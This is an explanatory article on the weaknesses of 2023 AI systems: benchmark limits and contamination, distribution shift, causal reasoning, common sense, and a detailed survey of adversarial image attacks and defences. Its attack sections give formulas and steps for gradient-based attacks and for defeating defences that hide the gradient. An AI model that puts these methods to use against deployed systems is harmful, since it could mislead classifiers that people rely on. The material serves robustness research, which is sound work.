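# Limits of 2023 AI systems: adversarial examples, distribution shift, causal reasoning and common sense

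## The AI systems of 2023 and how their weaknesses are measured

In 2023, critics of artificial intelligence commonly named four weaknesses. Deliberate changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, could cause a system to make mistakes. Systems did worse on data unlike their training data. They learned correlations but reasoned poorly about cause and effect. They also lacked common sense, the knowledge of everyday objects, people and situations that most adults have and rarely state. All four criticisms predate 2023, but they now applied to a new kind of system. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released at the end of 2022, had introduced the general public to language models, and within months a stronger model passed a simulated bar exam.

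### The systems

The AI systems of 2023 include programs with little in common except the way developers build them. An image classifier takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures paired with their captions, so it can rate how well any phrase fits any picture. Most medical models of the period did one job, such as finding pneumonia on chest X-rays. KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, learned mainly by playing against itself and plays better than human professionals. Language models continue a text, and can hold a conversation or sit an exam by doing so. Some of them, called vision-language models, take images and text together and answer in text.

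GPT-4, released on March 14, was the strongest language model of 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10%. In the same report, it scored 86.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, but ranked below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests that developers run their models on) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led that index for about a year, and by Epoch AI's count no later model has led for even a third as long. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024, and the lead has changed 17 times since then, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

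The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than those of 2023. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* page lists an index score of 122 for the model, against 173 for the best, and ranks it 187th of 248. GPT-4 correctly answers 36% of the graduate-level science questions in a test called GPQA Diamond, where the best score is 97%. The page also lists the model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. GPT-4's is five minutes, and the leader's is more than 17 hours. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, became common only in late 2024, so almost all the language models in experiments from 2023 are of the earlier type.

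### From average error to a test score

A model is a function $f_\theta$ whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters $\theta$. Developers collect $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its right answer $y_i$, and choose a loss $\ell$ that is large when the model's output is far from the answer. Training then nudges the parameters, over and over, in whatever direction lowers the average loss:

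$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

For an image classifier, $x_i$ is a photograph and $y_i$ is its label. For a language model, $x_i$ is a stretch of text and $y_i$ is the word or word fragment that comes next. The average doesn't take into account why an answer is right, so a model can learn any pattern that lowers it. Developers of chatbots add a second, much shorter phase of training on selected data and human ratings, which shapes how the model responds.

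To find out whether a model has merely memorised its examples, developers hold some back at random and test on those. The held-back examples played no part in setting $\theta$, so the average error on them is a fair estimate of the average error over the population that both sets came from. The textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* calls this a problem of estimating a mean. The estimate can be very precise. For example, treating MMLU's 14,042 questions as random draws from a larger pool gives GPT-4's score of 86.4% a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. But that precision applies only to the pool the questions came from. An introductory machine learning text from Princeton University states that a model's predictions are valid only for data from the distribution it was fitted on, where "distribution" means which inputs turn up and how often.

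In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example of how a network can fail on data unlike its training data. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, because it had learned to classify by position and ignore shape. At least three rules fit the training data perfectly: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules also give the right answers on new pictures with the same layout, so testing on such pictures cannot show which rule the network learned, however many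 are used.

Position was a shortcut here, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training or test data but has no lasting connection with it. Shortcuts are common in natural photographs. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a classifier can score well by detecting grass, and Geirhos and colleagues cite one that failed on cows at the beach. They also doubt that bigger datasets solve the problem, since a dataset many times larger can contain the same regularities.

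Test scores are still useful for comparing models. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems points out that accuracy figures fail to carry over even between similar datasets, while rankings carry over surprisingly well. If one model beats another on ImageNet, the photograph collection on which the field competed through the 2010s, it usually does so on other datasets too. Benchmarks of that era therefore helped people choose a model, but were poor at predicting how often it would be wrong in use. Rankings are less reliable for language models, because these train on much of the internet and outsiders rarely know which test questions a model has already seen. A worse model may rank higher because it was better prepared for the test, which Hardt compares to cramming for an exam.

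### The criticisms as people made them in 2023

The University of Sydney's *AI might be seemingly everywhere* (2023), an article by a lecturer in business analytics first published that January, describes three of the four weaknesses. It states that "Purely data-driven machine learning can only find correlations" and gives an example from medicine. Spotting an abnormality on a scan is pattern recognition, because the abnormality is either there or not. Choosing a treatment requires predicting what an action will do, and researchers run randomised trials for that.

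Suppose a drug has no effect, and a hospital has equal numbers of severely and mildly ill patients. Of the severely ill patients, 40% die, and 80% are given the drug. Of the mildly ill patients, 10% die, and 20% are given the drug. The hospital's records will then show that 34% of the patients who took the drug died, compared with 16% of those who did not. Data on who took the drug would therefore help a model predict deaths from these records, but withholding the drug would not prevent any deaths.

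Severity is a confounder in this example, a common cause that makes two variables move together even if neither affects the other. A trial removes its influence through an intervention, written do(X), which sets a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take. P(death | drug) is 34%, while P(death | do(drug)) is 25%, the same as without the drug. These two probabilities belong to the first and second levels of what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the ladder of causation. The Sydney article is right that the records alone, without further assumptions, cannot yield the second number. It is less clear what this implies about language models, since their training text includes the written results of a great many trials.

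The article illustrates common sense with a question from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic of deep learning. An eight-year-old's biological mother was in Barcelona at the time of the birth, and the father was in Tokyo. Where was the child born? ChatGPT replied that the question did not mention the birthplace. The answer is Barcelona, because a mother has to be present at the birth. This is an unstated requirement, a condition that a question leaves out but that decides the right answer, just as a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. The question can also be turned into a minimal pair, two questions that differ in one small fact which changes the right answer. Changing the mother's location to Lima does this, while changing the father's location should leave the answer the same. The article treats ChatGPT's failure as an anecdote and adds that it did solve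 some tasks of this sort.

The Sydney article mentions the third complaint, poor performance in unexpected situations, only in a picture caption, but it is a central claim of *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper written for the international AI Safety Summit and published in October 2023. The paper calls the leading systems "not robust" and says they "frequently fail in situations sufficiently unlike their training data". This is failure under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, a model trained on scans from one hospital's X-ray machines may be given scans from another's.

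An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. For example, an altered photograph of a bus may still look like a bus to people while a classifier labels it an ostrich. The UK government paper observed that this problem remained unsolved for image models, language models and other AI agents, despite thousands of publications on robustness. The paper cited mixed evidence on reasoning. Models did worse on reworded questions, which suggested memorisation, but there were also signs of a more general ability, since Google's PaLM could explain jokes nobody had told before.

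People who built or closely studied large models made milder versions of the same points. OpenAI conceded that GPT-4 made "simple reasoning errors" that were inconsistent with its competence in other areas. In *Common Sense* (2023), the abstract of a keynote lecture, the computer scientist Yejin Choi called very large models "(un)surprisingly brittle" and argued that they needed explicit everyday knowledge and better reasoning procedures as well as size. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, which covered 2023, found that AI outperformed people on several benchmarks for image classification and English but trailed them on visual common sense, planning and competition mathematics.

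These statements differ in strength and in how later evidence affects them. A better model can refute "often fails", which is a claim about frequency. A higher score would not refute "cannot learn causes from data alone", because that claim is about what is possible in principle, and a critic can always reply that the model got its answers some other way.

### Average case and worst case

A test score is an average, and two of the four criticisms concern things an average doesn't show. If a model fails badly on one input in a million, a test with 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of containing such a failure. A service that handles 100 million requests a day will have about 100 of them daily, and an attacker can search for one instead of waiting.

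Researchers who study attacks therefore measure a different quantity. They fix a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), which is the largest change to an input that the attacker may make; a common choice for images is 8/255 of the brightness range for each pixel value. Then they replace the ordinary loss on each example with the worst loss any permitted change $\delta$ can cause:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big] \quad\text{becomes}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

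Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right after the strongest known attack within the budget. A classifier that labels 95 of 100 photographs correctly, and 50 of them after the attack, has an accuracy of 95% and a robust accuracy of 50%. Nobody can try every perturbation $\delta$, so the measured robust accuracy is usually an upper limit that a better attack may lower.

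Exams designed for people almost entirely leave out worst-case failures. The OECD's *The encroachment of artificial intelligence* explains that an employer who tests an applicant's skills assumes the applicant will not make bizarre, catastrophic mistakes, because people with those skills generally don't. The chapter describes a partly automated car that drove at speed into the side of a truck, apparently because the system mistook the truck for sky, an error that driving examiners don't check for. An employer can learn a good deal about a human lawyer from a top bar exam score, partly because it is safe to assume the lawyer won't make mistakes of this kind. Employers could not safely assume this about GPT-4, even with the same score.

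### What a wrong answer shows, and a right one

A wrong answer can mean that a model lacks an ability or that it has the ability and did not use it. The clearest evidence for the second possibility is that the wording of a prompt affects results. The UK paper reports that encouraging a model to think "step by step" significantly improves its results on maths and logic problems. The new prompt does not change the model's parameters, so the lower score reflected the bad prompt as well as the model. This distinction makes no difference to someone relying on the answer, but it matters a great deal for forecasting, because improving a prompt takes almost no effort while adding a missing ability may require a new model.

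A model can also score poorly because it declines to answer, not because it lacks knowledge. In an experiment from *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), researchers removed the images from 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without them. GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4, scored 3.4%, far below the 20% expected from guessing, because it frequently and sensibly declined to answer.

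Sometimes a model fails because the test is flawed. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix the code described in 500 real bug reports. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious defects in 59.4% of the audited problems. In one case, the automatic tests required a specific function name that the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix using any other name failed.

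Correct answers need as much scrutiny as wrong ones, because the test questions, or close copies of them, may have been in the model's training data. This is called contamination. In the best-known case from 2023, the programmer Horace He noticed that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If the twenty problems were equally hard for the model, all ten successes would fall in the older group by chance about once in 185,000 tries. The blog post *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* reported that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before September 5, 2021, but none from after September 12. The model's training data ended that month.

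OpenAI checked its exams for contamination by searching the training data for three random 50-character snippets from each question. According to the post, this method would miss a question whose names and numbers had been changed. The objection doesn't apply to the Codeforces rating in OpenAI's own report, because OpenAI used recent problems for it, and GPT-4 did very badly on them. Nobody outside the company could run a before-and-after comparison for most of the other exams, so the size of the effect on those is unknown.

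Models released after GPT-4 have the same problem. In the SWE-bench audit, OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the test. All three could reproduce parts of the official solutions or problem texts. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a detail, recalled from the software's release notes, that the tests required but the problem statement omitted. The same benchmark was therefore understating what models could do on some problems and overstating it on others, and the total score didn't reveal either error.

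A model can use a shortcut to reach the right answer even when the question is new to it. The simplest check for shortcuts is to remove information the question supposedly requires. The other models in the medical experiment still scored well above 20% without the images. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with pictures, GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing any pictures, according to *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025).

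That figure could reflect general knowledge that narrows down the options, or quirks of the test. The paper's main method, which helps to separate these explanations, is to train a model on the text of some of a benchmark's questions, without images, and test it on the rest. This raised the score by 17.9 and 13.1 points on two benchmarks with template-written questions, so the model could work out some answers from the wording alone. The training helped little on MMMU, so GPT-4o's success there probably owes more to general knowledge than to quirks of the test.

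Test makers can remove many of these clues. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,000 medical image questions on which accuracy falls to 5.21% when a model gets only the text. They caution against concluding from the older tests that models never use the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) supports that caution. Some of the models it examined did depend on the X-ray. When shown random noise or an unrelated photograph instead, they answered "no" whenever they were asked whether a finding was present, so they were still right on every question whose correct answer was "no". A more informative test swaps in another patient's X-ray and checks whether the answer changes to match.

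## Adversarial images since 2013: how they are made and why defences fail

Researchers first saw how far worst-case accuracy can fall below average accuracy in image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from photographs that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled correctly. For each one they searched for the smallest change that would make the network give a wrong label of their choice. Write the photograph as a list $x$ of $m$ brightness values between 0 and 1, the change as $r$ and the wrong label as $l$. They minimised

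$$c\,\|r\| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\,l)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The first term keeps the change small, the second is low only when the network answers $l$, and $c$ sets the balance between them.

The search succeeded on every image tried, in every network studied. Altered photographs of quite different things were all labelled "ostrich". Over 64 images, the average change was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

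One small network in the study read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Adversarial changes averaging 0.065 per pixel reduced its accuracy to zero, while random noise more than four times as large caused errors on only 4.3% of images. The altered digits also fooled other networks, including ones with a different number of layers and ones trained on a separate half of the data. The success rate ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks, but it was often too high to be explained by quirks of a single training run. An attacker could therefore prepare an image on one network and use it against another whose parameters were secret, as people later did with commercial vision-language models.

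### How tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples sat in rare "pockets" among the possible images, which random sampling would almost never hit. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed something simpler. Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the weights are $w$ and the change to the image is $\eta$, the new score is

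$$w^\top(x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top\eta$$

An attacker who may change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$ increases the score most by adding $\epsilon$ to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracting it from every pixel with a negative weight. The change is therefore $\eta=\epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$. With $n$ pixel values and an average absolute weight of $m$, it raises the score by $\epsilon m n$.

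CIFAR-10, the dataset used in most of this research, contains small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose the weights all have size 0.01 and the budget is 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. The attacker can shift the score by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If each value instead moves up or down at random by the same amount, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is 0.0314 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017.

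If a positive score means "cat", a negative one means "dog", and a photograph scores 0.5, the aligned change lowers the score to −0.46 and flips the label. A random change would have to be almost 29 times its typical size to flip it, so a developer who tested the classifier with random noise would conclude that it was very stable. The advantage of aligned changes over random ones is √n, so it grows with resolution, from 55 here to 388 for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

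### From one step to many

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear around any one image for the same trick to work. The gradient of the loss plays the part of the weights, since it gives the direction in which each pixel value would have to move to raise the loss. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step of the largest permitted size:

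$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The attacker computes this gradient with the same method used in training, but holds the parameters $\theta$ fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, a network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. That budget is large, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people read them easily.

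A single step goes wrong if the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent, now the standard attack, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal S$ is the set of permitted changes, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any pixel value outside the permitted range back to its nearest edge. With a budget of 8 brightness levels and $\alpha = 2$, a pixel value of 100 can rise to 102, 104, 106 and 108 but no further, and it can fall again if the gradient changes sign.

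In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues checked whether projected gradient descent gets stuck in poor solutions. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs produced many different altered images, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. If so, a network that withstands projected gradient descent should withstand a large family of attacks, including ones not yet invented.

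### Adversarial training and its price

The same researchers turned the attack into a method of training. The developer adjusts the parameters to lower the worst-case loss defined earlier, instead of the ordinary average:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Throughout training, the developer attacks each batch of images using the network's current parameters, then updates the parameters on the altered images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps per batch on CIFAR-10, which makes each update take roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

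Their network got 45.8% of test images right under a 20-step attack with a budget of 8/255. On unaltered images it was 87.3% accurate, against 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training, so it made more than twice as many mistakes. Attacks were less effective when the attacker knew less about the network. Accuracy was 64.2% on images altered using a separately trained copy of the robust network, and 86.0% on images altered using an ordinarily trained copy.

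The success of adversarial training depended heavily on the strength of the attack used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on one-step adversarial examples, which cut the error rate under one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that when the permitted changes are large, such networks learn to handle only the narrow set of images the one-step method produces and have no robustness against many-step attacks. The size of the network also mattered. Small networks trained against the strong attack assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn the task well from unaltered images. A robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary between classes, because a simple boundary that separates the original images may still cut through the small boxes of permitted changes around them.

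### Defences that hid the gradient

Adversarial training is slow and reduces accuracy, so other researchers looked for defences without these drawbacks. Many of their defences did well against projected gradient descent because they made the gradient useless to an attacker. Adversarial examples still existed, but the standard attack no longer found them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven worked this way.

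Some of these defences put a filter $g$ in front of the classifier $f$, for instance one that cleans up the image, and the filter had no usable gradient. But a filter of this kind has to leave the picture looking much the same, so $g(x)\approx x$. Athalye and colleagues therefore ran the image through the filter as usual and then computed the gradient as if the filter were not there:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

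The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. When a defence changed the image or the network at random, the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. Other defences ran a long optimisation loop on each image, so the attackers rewrote the problem in variables that let them skip the loop.

Accuracy under these attacks fell to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences, and to 55% for the seventh, which was proposed for the much easier MNIST digits. The two defences that did not hide the gradient were both forms of adversarial training. One kept 15% accuracy against smaller perturbations, and the other, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47%, about what they had reported.

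The paper also lists symptoms that could have helped developers catch the problem themselves. Something is wrong if a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, if an attacker who cannot see the parameters does better than one who can, or if an attack allowed to change the image without limit ever fails. Even careful developers are at a disadvantage, because they have to show that no attack works, while a critic needs to find only one that does. Some methods provide a mathematical guarantee for each image, but the accuracy they can guarantee is usually far below the accuracy the network appears to have under attack.

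### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Two years later the problem was still common. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of it to the loss that attackers usually maximise. If $z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$, $p_i$ the probability it assigns to that class and $y$ the right answer, the gradient of this loss is

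$$\sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x\big(z_i-z_y\big)$$

When the network is almost certain of the right answer, the probability $p_i$ of every wrong class is close to 0, so the sum is also close to 0 and the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of the network's decisions. A network could therefore appear robust because it was overconfident. For one published defence, dividing the scores by a constant gave a far more accurate estimate of its robustness. Croce and Hein replaced the loss with a ratio of differences between scores, in which any such constant cancels.

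Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with the new ratio. Another searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The last uses no gradients, only the model's outputs on up to 5,000 trial images, so it is useful against defences that hide the gradient. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the test on more than 50 models from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases. A version that used slightly more computation left only one exception. For 13 models, robust accuracy was more than 10 percentage points below the reported figure.

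*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that tests submitted models with AutoAttack, using fixed perturbation budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. It excludes models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation loop on each input. These features resemble the three tricks that Athalye and colleagues had found, and no standard test reliably measures the robustness of such models. Anyone may submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and the leaderboard then shows the lower accuracy.

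The best results have risen steadily, though more slowly recently. The 2023 figures below come from a copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website. The latest figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones.

| Best robust model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
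|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% | Mądry and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | Croce and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | *Initial Query* |
| CIFAR-10, July 2026 | 93.6% | 75.28% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet, July 2026 | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |

The 2017 figure was measured with projected gradient descent and the later ones with AutoAttack or stronger tests, so the table slightly understates the progress. Both leading models in July 2026 date from 2024, and the leaderboard listed no newer model at that time. The 2023 model also trained on 50 million synthetic images.

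CIFAR-10 is a set of thumbnail images in ten categories. An attacker with full access to the best CIFAR-10 model can still make it misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right, using changes that are hard to see. On CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images in a hundred categories, the best robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) is 44.78%.

Robust models are also still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered pictures. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, and the most robust CIFAR-10 model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as the best ordinary one. Part of that gap comes from the design of the networks rather than adversarial training. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and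 8.5 on ImageNet. For about half of the models he used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Anyone who runs a classifier that nobody has a motive to attack would lose accuracy without gaining anything, which may be one reason adversarial training is much more common in research papers than in products.

### What the scores leave out

A robust accuracy of 75% applies to only one kind of change. The budget of 8/255 limits how much each pixel value can change, and does not cover an attacker who rotates the picture, shifts its colours or alters a few pixels a lot. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of how researchers test defences, describes an experiment with 16 models, nine kinds of attack and 20 strengths of each. When the attacker could choose the most effective attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

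The survey also shows that defences are still overrated for the reasons known since 2018. In diffusion purification, a developer passes each picture through an image generator that removes noise, hoping it will also remove the attacker's changes. Talluri reports that in 2025 Kassis and colleagues found two errors in earlier tests of this defence, which had computed the gradients incorrectly and sampled too little of its randomness. When they corrected both, the defence's robustness collapsed. AutoAttack can also overrate defences, since a newer attack did more damage than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

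### Why adversarial examples exist

More than a decade after adversarial examples were discovered, researchers do not agree on what causes them, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) acknowledge in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* before offering their own explanation. The linear explanation remains the simplest. It correctly predicted that a crude one-step attack would work, and it helps explain why adversarial examples carry over between networks. If networks that learn the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier, a change that follows its weights should fool them all in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with a deep network and a simple linear one. When both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

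The linear explanation is not literally true, though. Many networks are built from pieces that are each exactly linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to find every piece along a straight line between two images. The line from an image to its adversarial version crosses many pieces, and tends to cross more than a line in a random direction. The network could still be roughly linear if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes.

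The results of Mądry and colleagues give some idea of how rough the linear approximation is. If their network were exactly linear within the perturbation budget, one attack step would do as much damage as twenty. One step lowered its accuracy from 87.3% to 56.1%, and twenty steps lowered it to 45.8%, so the linear approximation accounts for about three quarters of the damage. The network had adversarial training, and the share may differ in other networks.

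Linearity explains how an attacker can exploit the weights but not why training produces weights like these. Szegedy and colleagues saw a hint of this in their first experiments. When they forced a linear digit classifier to keep its weights very small, an attacker needed changes more than twice as large, but the classifier's test error rose from 7.4% to 20%. Tanay and Griffin's *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) attributes the problem to the position of the boundary between classes. As Salvatore and colleagues summarise it, the boundary can tilt so that it passes very close to real images, in directions in which real images hardly vary. Few training examples lie in those directions, so ordinary training does not push the boundary away.

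#### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues gave a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They proposed that photographs contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that do predict the class. A network learns these patterns because they lower its error. An attacker can then change the network's answer by making a small change to the image that erases or reverses them.

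To test the idea, they altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that wrong class. To a person, the labels in the resulting dataset look wrong, with pictures of dogs labelled "cat" and pictures of ships labelled "frog". Yet a new network trained only on these images did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The visible content of the training images pointed to the wrong answers, so the network must have learned from the faint patterns that the alterations had added.

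This is strong evidence that at least some adversarial changes carry real information about the class. Shortcuts such as the grass behind a cow fail when the setting changes, but these fragile patterns can keep predicting the right answer in new photographs until somebody tampers with them. On this account, adversarial training should reduce ordinary accuracy because it makes the network give up useful information. The account does not identify the patterns or explain why they are so easy to reverse. Salvatore and colleagues accept the experiment but object that it would not explain their observation that, in robust networks, the whole set of images assigned to a class changes shape.

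#### Too many dimensions

Salvatore and colleagues asked how large that set is. For the class "cat", they considered every possible image to which a network gives a probability above 90% of being a cat. To sample from this set they started with random noise and adjusted the pixels along the gradient until the probability passed 90%. They then measured in how many independent directions the samples varied. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along direction $j$, the participation ratio is

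$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The participation ratio equals 1 if all the variation lies along one line and 3,072 if a set of CIFAR-10-sized images varies equally in every direction. It was about 3,060 for an ordinary network and about 10 for real photographs of a class. A second method, which estimates the dimension from the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was more than 130,000 out of 150,528 for the network and about 20 for photographs. CLIP gave similar results, and its number was no different for "a photo of a bedroom" than for a string of random letters.

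The proposed link to adversarial examples is geometric. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to nearly every point, so a photograph of a dog will have some "cat" image right beside it. In a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$, the expected squared distance from a random image to the set is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6}-R\Big\}^2$$

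where $R$ is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term is 510 for a set of 10 dimensions and 2 for one of 3,060. With both terms, the distance in their simulation fell from about 500 to about 50. A budget of 8/255 on every pixel value allows a squared distance of only about 3, so the simplified model gets the direction of the effect right but does not by itself put an adversarial example within reach.

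The explanation predicts that more robust networks should have sets of lower dimension, and that these sets should lie further from a random image. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, and the same trends appeared on ImageNet. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of around 250, far below 3,060 but still about 25 times that of photographs. Samples from an ordinary network look like static, but in the most robust networks a few of the classes with the lowest dimension yielded pictures that a person can recognise as a horse, a dog or a deer.

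The two predictions are less independent than they seem. Every sample begins as random noise, which varies equally in all directions. If a network needs only tiny changes before it answers "cat", the samples will still be mostly noise, so the measured dimension will be high and the measured distance short for the same reason. The 90% threshold also complicates the comparison, because robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on the photographs they get right. The threshold therefore picks out unusually extreme images for them and fairly ordinary ones for standard networks. None of the 18 networks had been trained to lower the dimension, so a low dimension could be a consequence of robustness and not its cause. The obvious next experiment is to train a network to lower the dimension and see whether it becomes more robust.

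The relationship is also uneven. One network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% had participation ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, depending on the class, and all its samples looked like noise. A network can evidently get a good part of the way to today's best robust accuracy while the set of images it classifies as cats still extends in most of the possible directions.

The three explanations are compatible. An ordinary network could learn fragile patterns, near-linearity could let an attacker reverse many of them at once, and the result could look from outside like a set of very high dimension. None of the explanations has yet led to a defence that closes the gap.

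### Whether adversarial images fool people

Researchers choose the budget so that a person would still give the original label, and Salvatore and colleagues assume that changes which fool networks do not fool people. Experiments suggest that this is nearly right. Elsayed and colleagues reported in 2018 that images designed to fool several networks at once also led people to make more mistakes when the images appeared for only a fraction of a second. In 2023 Veerabadran and colleagues gave people unlimited time and asked, for example, which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat. People chose the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even though neither picture showed a cat.

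These effects on people are only a slight lean in a forced choice, whereas the networks went from a correct answer to a confident wrong one. But people have also faced a much weaker attack. Nobody can compute the gradient of a human visual system, so the experiments used images generated from networks and transferred them to people. Images transferred from an ordinary network barely affected the robust network of Mądry and colleagues either, but that network lost almost half its accuracy to an attacker who had its parameters. Nobody knows how people would fare against an attack designed for human vision.

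By contrast, random noise can hinder people more than a network. Szegedy and colleagues added so much of it to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet a network still classified 51% correctly.

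## Go programs and vision-language models fooled, 2022 to 2026

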